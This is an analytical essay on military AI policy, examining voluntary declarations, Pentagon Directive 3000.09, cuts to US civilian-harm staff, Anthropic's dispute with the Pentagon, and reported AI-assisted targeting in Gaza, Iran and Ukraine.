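A safety claim that wins over the public may also make it easier for an army to buy and use a weapon. Campaigners against AI weapons suspect that talk of protecting civilians has helped governments adopt military AI quickly, attack more readily and offer voluntary principles in place of a treaty. Many officials and defence analysts reply that principles and internal rules are the only limits major powers will accept, and that these already prevent harm. Governments' actions since 2023 partly test both views. Most of the evidence is American, because the United States publishes more about its forces than China or Russia does.

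### How standards could slip, and how armies hold back

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks, describes how protection could weaken without any government deciding to weaken it. Armies field AI systems before engineers have tested them properly, so the testing happens in combat. Commanders then use the systems to strike faster, which leaves officers less time to check each target. The officers start to trust the software's suggestions, partly because they cannot see how it reached them. Human Rights Watch argues that an army that chooses a faster method cannot use lack of time to excuse skipping precautions. It wants governments to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until they agree on safeguards.

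Humanitarian claims play little part in Human Rights Watch's account, which mostly blames the race for military advantage and suppliers who stress urgency. One of its examples is Project ASGARD, a targeting system that British forces tested in Estonia in 2025. Its backers presented it as a way to double the army's lethality by cutting the time to find and strike a target from hours or days to minutes. A humanitarian claim might still help such a project by reassuring critics, but armies evidently have strong reasons to adopt AI without one.

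The case for voluntary restraint rests on decisions like the Pentagon's choice not to field LOCAAS, a small American missile that could search 62 square miles for mobile missile launchers and attack any it recognised. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) reports that the missile passed its tests, but that Pentagon leaders thought the risk of hitting something else was too high, especially on longer or wider searches. A radio link would have solved the problem, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something to attack.

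No treaty required the Pentagon to shelve LOCAAS, so the decision is good evidence that a military can restrain itself. CNAS proposed seven principles to preserve the same caution as AI improved. But leaders can reverse a voluntary decision, and a government in a hurry puts more pressure on such rules than the Pentagon did in the LOCAAS years.

### Declarations that bind nobody

In February 2023 the United States published a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, and in November it relaunched a revised version with other governments. The revised version is not legally binding, but states that endorse it agree, among other things, to review new systems for legality, test them throughout their service, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch them off. It omits the February version's promise of human control over decisions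 to use nuclear weapons.

The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in the same month as the American announcement. South Korea and Spain hosted the next two. The table's figures for the summits in Seoul and Spain come from *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Hiebert's essay for a Canadian think tank.

| Text | What it promises | Who supported it | Who stayed out |
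|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Ten measures, including legal reviews, testing and an off switch | Nearly 60 states by late 2024, among them Britain, Israel and Austria | China, Russia, India |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | A general call for responsible use | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Israel; the hosts did not invite Russia |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | A "Blueprint for Action" with principles for military AI | More than 60 states, including the United States | China |
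| REAIM, Spain, February 2026 | "Pathways to Action", meant to put the earlier principles into practice | 35 of the 85 participating states | United States, China, Russia, Israel |

Signing one of these texts is weak evidence of a government's view of a treaty. Austria, the most active supporter of a treaty, endorsed the Political Declaration, and so did Israel, which opposes one. South Korea hosted the Seoul summit and was among the countries resisting binding rules in November 2026. The refusals to sign in Spain match governments' positions on a treaty more closely. The United States, Russia and Israel all reject a treaty, and China's proposed ban would cover very little. But dozens of other governments also declined to sign, and many of them probably favour a treaty, since most governments do.

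The summit in Spain complicates the argument that voluntary rules are the only restraint major powers accept, because the United States accepted such rules in 2023 and 2024 but declined them under a new president in 2026. Critics argue that opponents of a treaty use principles as a substitute for one, but if that were so, those opponents should have welcomed the principles offered in Spain. Nine months later, however, the United States was still proposing optional guidelines in Geneva, so the substitute remained useful to it there.

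Blanchard's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* reports that some policymakers fear modest steps will use up the opportunity for meaningful rules, while others see political declarations as a stage in building a norm. Events so far give little support to the first view. More and more states became ready to negotiate on the GGE's draft in 2025 and 2026, so the declarations had evidently not satisfied the governments that wanted more. They may have helped the few that wanted less by giving them something to support instead. Human Rights Watch also objects that the vague word "responsible" can obscure states' existing duties.

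The UN General Assembly's work on military AI is even less promising. The Assembly passed its first resolution on this wider subject in December 2024, with Russia voting against. Resolution 80/58 followed a year later and led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. Governments, companies and campaigners could discuss decision-support systems there, which are outside the GGE's mandate, but the meeting had no power to make rules.

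### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main limit on autonomous weapons is a policy that dates from 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires that weapons undergo realistic testing and allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve certain weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive does not apply to mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand.

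CNAS points out that the directive does not require anyone to watch a weapon or be able to stop it throughout an attack. It sets up a procedure for leaders to approve or reject new uses of autonomy, including fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) reads the directive in much the same way and objects to it because developers may proceed as long as they follow existing law and the Pentagon's own processes and principles.

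It is hard to tell whether the procedure has ever stopped a weapon. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon autonomous enough to trigger it, or perhaps officials had waived it, as the directive allows "in cases of urgent military need". If nobody had proposed one, the rule may have been very effective, since designers can avoid the review by leaving an operator in charge, or there may have been little interest in such weapons. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days, with its reasons and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. Legislators can then object, but the notice alone does not stop the weapon.

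In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy for accelerating military AI that called for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers", as Hiebert quotes it. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* said this memo had "apparently" removed the requirement for appropriate human judgement. The directive remained in place, however, and in May the two writers for the Lieber Institute still described it as the foundation of American policy.

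On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive. The memorandum also reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. His letter opens with the danger to American troops and their allies, presumably because he thought Hegseth would care more about them than about foreign civilians. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for a more limited update. The update was due in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version.

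Meanwhile, the department kept reorganising around the weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to combine and improve drone operations (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). On 2 December Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reported that leaders were still working out how to set it up.

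### The staff who were meant to protect civilians

Safety claims about weapons would be more credible from an army that also spent money on protecting civilians in other ways. In August 2022, after press investigations into botched air strikes, the Pentagon adopted a plan of 133 actions to protect civilians, due by September 2025. Staff at the regional commands would map where civilians lived, challenge planned strikes and assess reports of deaths. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would train people and collect data. Congress wrote the centre and the duty to have a civilian-harm policy into law.

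The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's eleven objectives and partly completed the other four. It had fully met none by the deadline. Some of the problems predated Hegseth. Fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee did not decide which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024. But in February 2025 senior officials proposed major changes, and many offices stopped or reversed their work without waiting for a decision.

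Hegseth asked the military's top commanders that year how far to cut the programme, expecting them to agree that it was a distraction. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), an investigation by ProPublica, reports that none agreed. Nine chose the option that kept most of it but cut its staff by 65%, and two asked to keep all of it. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, warned that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification".

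Central Command also told Hegseth's staff that the programme made its forces "more lethal". The officers were presenting civilian protection as a way to fight better, which reversed the strategic framing used in Geneva, where diplomats had presented military technology as a way to protect civilians. The officers may have believed it, since a strike on the wrong house also misses the enemy. But they would have had good reason to say so to Hegseth even if they did not.

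The cuts went much further than the commanders had advised. The programme shrank from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time, according to Defense One. Central Command kept one of its 16 people. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*, by an advocate at the Center for Civilians in Conflict, gives lower starting figures, of more than 160 people overall and about ten at Central Command, but describes similarly deep cuts. The centre's staff fell from 40 to nine and was still nine in July 2026, according to Turse (2026), *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. The centre had lost its planned database of civilian harm and was developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments.

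In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law behind the programme, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. The law remained in force, so the centre stayed open, but the Inspector General warned that the department might not be complying with its own legally required policy. When Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary for policy, replied that the centre still had staff, the Inspector General answered that the law also gives it specific tasks. Wes Bryant, who used to run the centre's harm assessments, told Turse that Hegseth's team kept it mostly "to be able to say they are following the law".

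In April 2026, Colby proposed restoring 70 full-time posts, roughly the reduced version of the plan that most of the commanders had preferred a year earlier. In August this was still a proposal. Officials had once estimated that the full plan would cost $72.8 million a year, about 0.005% of the $1.5 trillion the Pentagon requested for 2027. The request appears to include no money for the plan. Allam and Rose (2026) report in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that in September the United States also stayed away from a meeting of the international group on civilian harm that it had co-founded.

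The record is evidence against relying on internal rules alone. Most of what the Pentagon created by policy disappeared within months, while the parts Congress put into law survived in a much reduced form.

It is harder to show how many deaths the cuts caused. The Pentagon acknowledged that American operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), a figure that excludes air strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific. Defense One attributes all 153 deaths to the spring air campaign in Yemen, and most of them to just two strikes. One different decision could therefore have changed the year's total by dozens. Other policies also changed. Former and current officials told Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, that the administration had let lower-ranking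 officers authorise lethal force and had broadened the categories of target. By their account, leaders lowered the threshold for using force because they wanted it lower, without claiming that better weapons had made this safe.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, had for some time been the only AI developer whose models the Pentagon used on classified networks. It refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon instead wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use". Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* traces this condition to the January strategy.

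On 27 February 2026 Hegseth directed officials to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would bar it from working with military contractors. The Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI the same day. An OpenAI official said its models would run only in the cloud, so nobody could build them directly into weapons. According to the Lieber Institute's writers, the agreement referred to existing policy on human control. How much that reference limits the Pentagon depends partly on whether it means the 2023 directive or whatever version is in force, since the president ordered a rewrite in June.

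According to Hiebert, Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons at least until its models were reliable enough not to fire on civilians or friendly soldiers. Like the campaigners' argument about distinction, this objection could stop applying as the technology improves. The Pentagon's position matches that of American diplomats in Geneva, who argue that existing law is a sufficient limit. Officials can also reasonably say that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how its army fights.

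The dispute showed that one company's safety limits can do little to slow adoption if a competitor will take the contract. Anthropic's two limits also did not cover decision support, and Hiebert cites reports that American forces relied on Claude for intelligence assessments and strike planning in Iran within hours of the designation.

### Gaza

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published the testimony of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, an Israeli AI targeting system that reportedly scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The officers said the system had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and that a check of a sample had found about 10% wrongly marked. They said officers often spent about twenty seconds on each person before approving a strike, and that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian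 deaths in an attack on a junior fighter.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to verify each target independently. The Lieber Institute's writers repeat several of the officers' figures as fact, but outsiders have not been able to verify them. The officers had direct knowledge, and the military has reason to deny their account of approvals made under pressure. Its denial could also be truthful if it defined "identify" narrowly, so the two accounts may overlap more than they seem to.

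If the officers' figures are right, checking all 37,000 people took about 206 hours, or five working weeks for one officer, and about 3,700 of those people did not belong to an armed group. The number wrongly attacked would be smaller, because the army did not attack everyone on the list. Whether 10% is a bad error rate depends on how often officers erred without the software. The testimony does not include that rate, and a defender of such systems would need it to show that they protect anybody.

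Human Rights Watch examined four digital tools that Israeli forces used in Gaza and concluded that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. But people decided how many civilian deaths to accept, and that rule probably mattered at least as much as the software. Lavender reportedly supplied nearly unlimited targets, which removes the limit on strikes that can keep rebound in check. The army could have accepted more civilian deaths without Lavender, though, and Israel's leaders wanted a far heavier campaign after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023.

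The Lieber Institute's post also gives an estimate of 72,000 civilian casualties in the first fifteen months and says that AI-assisted targeting contributed to it. That number looks wrong. Gaza's health ministry had recorded about 47,000 deaths by January 2025, fifteen months into the war, and its count did not pass 70,000 until late November 2025. The ministry does not separate civilians from fighters or identify which deaths involved software. Its count misses many bodies under the rubble, so the real total is probably higher, but nobody can calculate Lavender's share of it.

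### Iran

The United States has openly described using AI to find possible targets and speed up decisions in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. According to Human Rights Watch, American forces reportedly used Palantir's targeting platform, Maven, together with Claude to rank targets and help choose munitions. Senior officials credited AI for much of the campaign's scale and pace, though speed is what worries critics most.

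On the first day, an American strike hit a primary school in the city of Minab. Turse reports that it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Hegseth told Congress that the United States does not target civilians and would investigate the strike. The Pentagon had not published its findings by August, but early reports attributed the strike to outdated intelligence.

Some critics have attributed targeting errors in the war to over-reliance on AI, but the early reports do not establish that software put the school on a target list. Software that ranks targets from an old database will quickly pass on the database's mistakes. A planner with paper maps could also make the mistake, as American planners did with the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Specialists in mapping the civilian surroundings of a target might have caught the error. Central Command had one person left from its civilian-protection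 team, but it is unclear whether a full team would have reviewed that target.

No reliable total of civilian deaths exists for the war. Just Security mentions reports of at least 1,700 civilian casualties in Iran, but "casualties" usually includes the wounded, and the figure does not come from a named count. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, told senators that his staff had not looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools. Five days later he told a House committee that they had done so over the weekend, and that only the Minab strike matched an American one. Some of the others may have been Israeli strikes, since Israel was also bombing Iran. But his staff could hardly have visited the sites in a weekend, and in Iraq and Syria reviews without site visits missed most of the deaths.

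### Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine use drones with some autonomy. Human Rights Watch lists Ukraine's Saker Scout and Russia's Lancet among the weapons that integrate AI into selecting or attacking targets, and says that such systems lower the barriers to using lethal force. Much of this autonomy is limited to the last stretch of flight, where jamming would cut the radio link. A pilot typically chooses a vehicle, and software then steers the drone to it. The GGE's final definition would probably exclude such a drone, because a person chose the specific target. Other drones can reportedly search for targets themselves. Published accounts of autonomous attacks are hard to confirm because investigators can rarely tell from the wreckage whether a person or software chose the target.

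Most civilian deaths in Ukraine have causes other than AI weapons. The UN's human rights monitors counted about 2,500 civilians killed there in 2025. Short-range drones killed nearly 600 of them, more than twice as many as the year before. Human pilots fly most of these drones by camera. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in 2025 that Russian drone units had deliberately hunted civilians in and around Kherson. These attacks combined precise weapons with close human control, and they challenge the view that human control is enough, because neither protects civilians from an army that means to kill them.

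### The United States and China against the four tests

If a government's humanitarian argument is sincere, its statements in other forums, its spending, the checks it accepts and its response to bad news should all be consistent with it. The United States opposes a treaty, while China proposed in 2022 to prohibit some autonomous weapons. Austria supports a treaty more firmly than China does, but it has no comparable weapons programme to test its statements against.

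The American result depends on who was president. Under Joe Biden the government was reasonably consistent. It told the UN that autonomous weapons could spare civilians, and it also paid for the civilian-harm programme, updated the directive and signed the Seoul blueprint. Under Trump the Pentagon was still saying in May 2025 that the weapons might pose less risk to civilians, but Hegseth was already dismantling the programme. That September he promised "Maximum lethality, not tepid legality". He made the cuts even though Central Command had told him they would make misidentification more likely. A government that wanted new weapons chiefly to avoid hitting the wrong people would not have made those cuts.

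Both administrations did poorly on outside checks. In its 2024 submission to the UN, the Biden administration praised automatic logs but did not commit states to keeping them, and under Trump the department stopped funding its harm database. Their responses to contrary evidence were more mixed. The 2022 plan responded to damaging press reports. Colby proposed restoring 70 posts about six weeks after Minab, although pressure from Congress and the commanders may explain this better than a change of mind.

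China's conduct is easier to reconcile with its declarations, but mainly because the ban it proposes is so narrow. Hiebert describes research at Georgetown University on thousands of Chinese military procurement requests since 2022, which found prototypes meant to identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. These prototypes do not contradict a ban that covers only weapons that nobody can stop and that kill regardless of the target. China also backed away from voluntary principles, endorsing them in The Hague, abstaining in Seoul and refusing in Spain. It would let each country decide how to keep its own weapons under control.

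There is almost no Chinese evidence for the remaining tests. Procurement requests show what an army wants to buy, but they might not include spending on civilian protection. China has also not fought a major war with these weapons, so it has had no case like Minab to respond to. The American record looks worse on several tests partly because Congress, inspectors and journalists have exposed it. Secrecy would hide any failures by a government, so a lack of public evidence should not earn it the benefit of the doubt.

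### What cannot be inferred about cause

Protective claims and adoption did not rise together in the United States, which is evidence against the claims driving adoption. US delegates made the claims most fully between 2018 and 2020, and the country's strongest safeguards came in 2022 and 2023. Adoption accelerated most in 2025 and 2026, when officials spoke mainly of lethality and dominance. China and Russia built similar weapons, though Russia made the protective claim and China relied largely on other arguments. Rivalry, cheaper technology and the example of Ukraine would explain all three programmes.

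Safety claims may still have had a slower effect by helping to hold off negotiations before armies depended on the weapons, when a treaty would have been easiest to write. But the United States and Russia would probably have withheld consensus even without these claims.

The evidence that responsible-use rules reduce harm has a similar gap. The civilian-protection teams had barely reached full strength when the cuts began, and the wars before and after 2025 differed in enemy, terrain and orders. Central Command's officers believed that the teams improved targeting, and they were in a position to know, but they were also defending their own staff. Researchers could learn more from the files by comparing strikes that a team reviewed before 2025 with later strikes on similar targets that no team reviewed.

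An army could test decision-support software in a trial during ordinary operations. It would withhold the software's recommendations from officers assessing a random share of proposed targets. Investigators who did not know which officers had seen the recommendations would later check both sets of targets. The trial would also show how often officers with the software approved a target that colleagues without it rejected.
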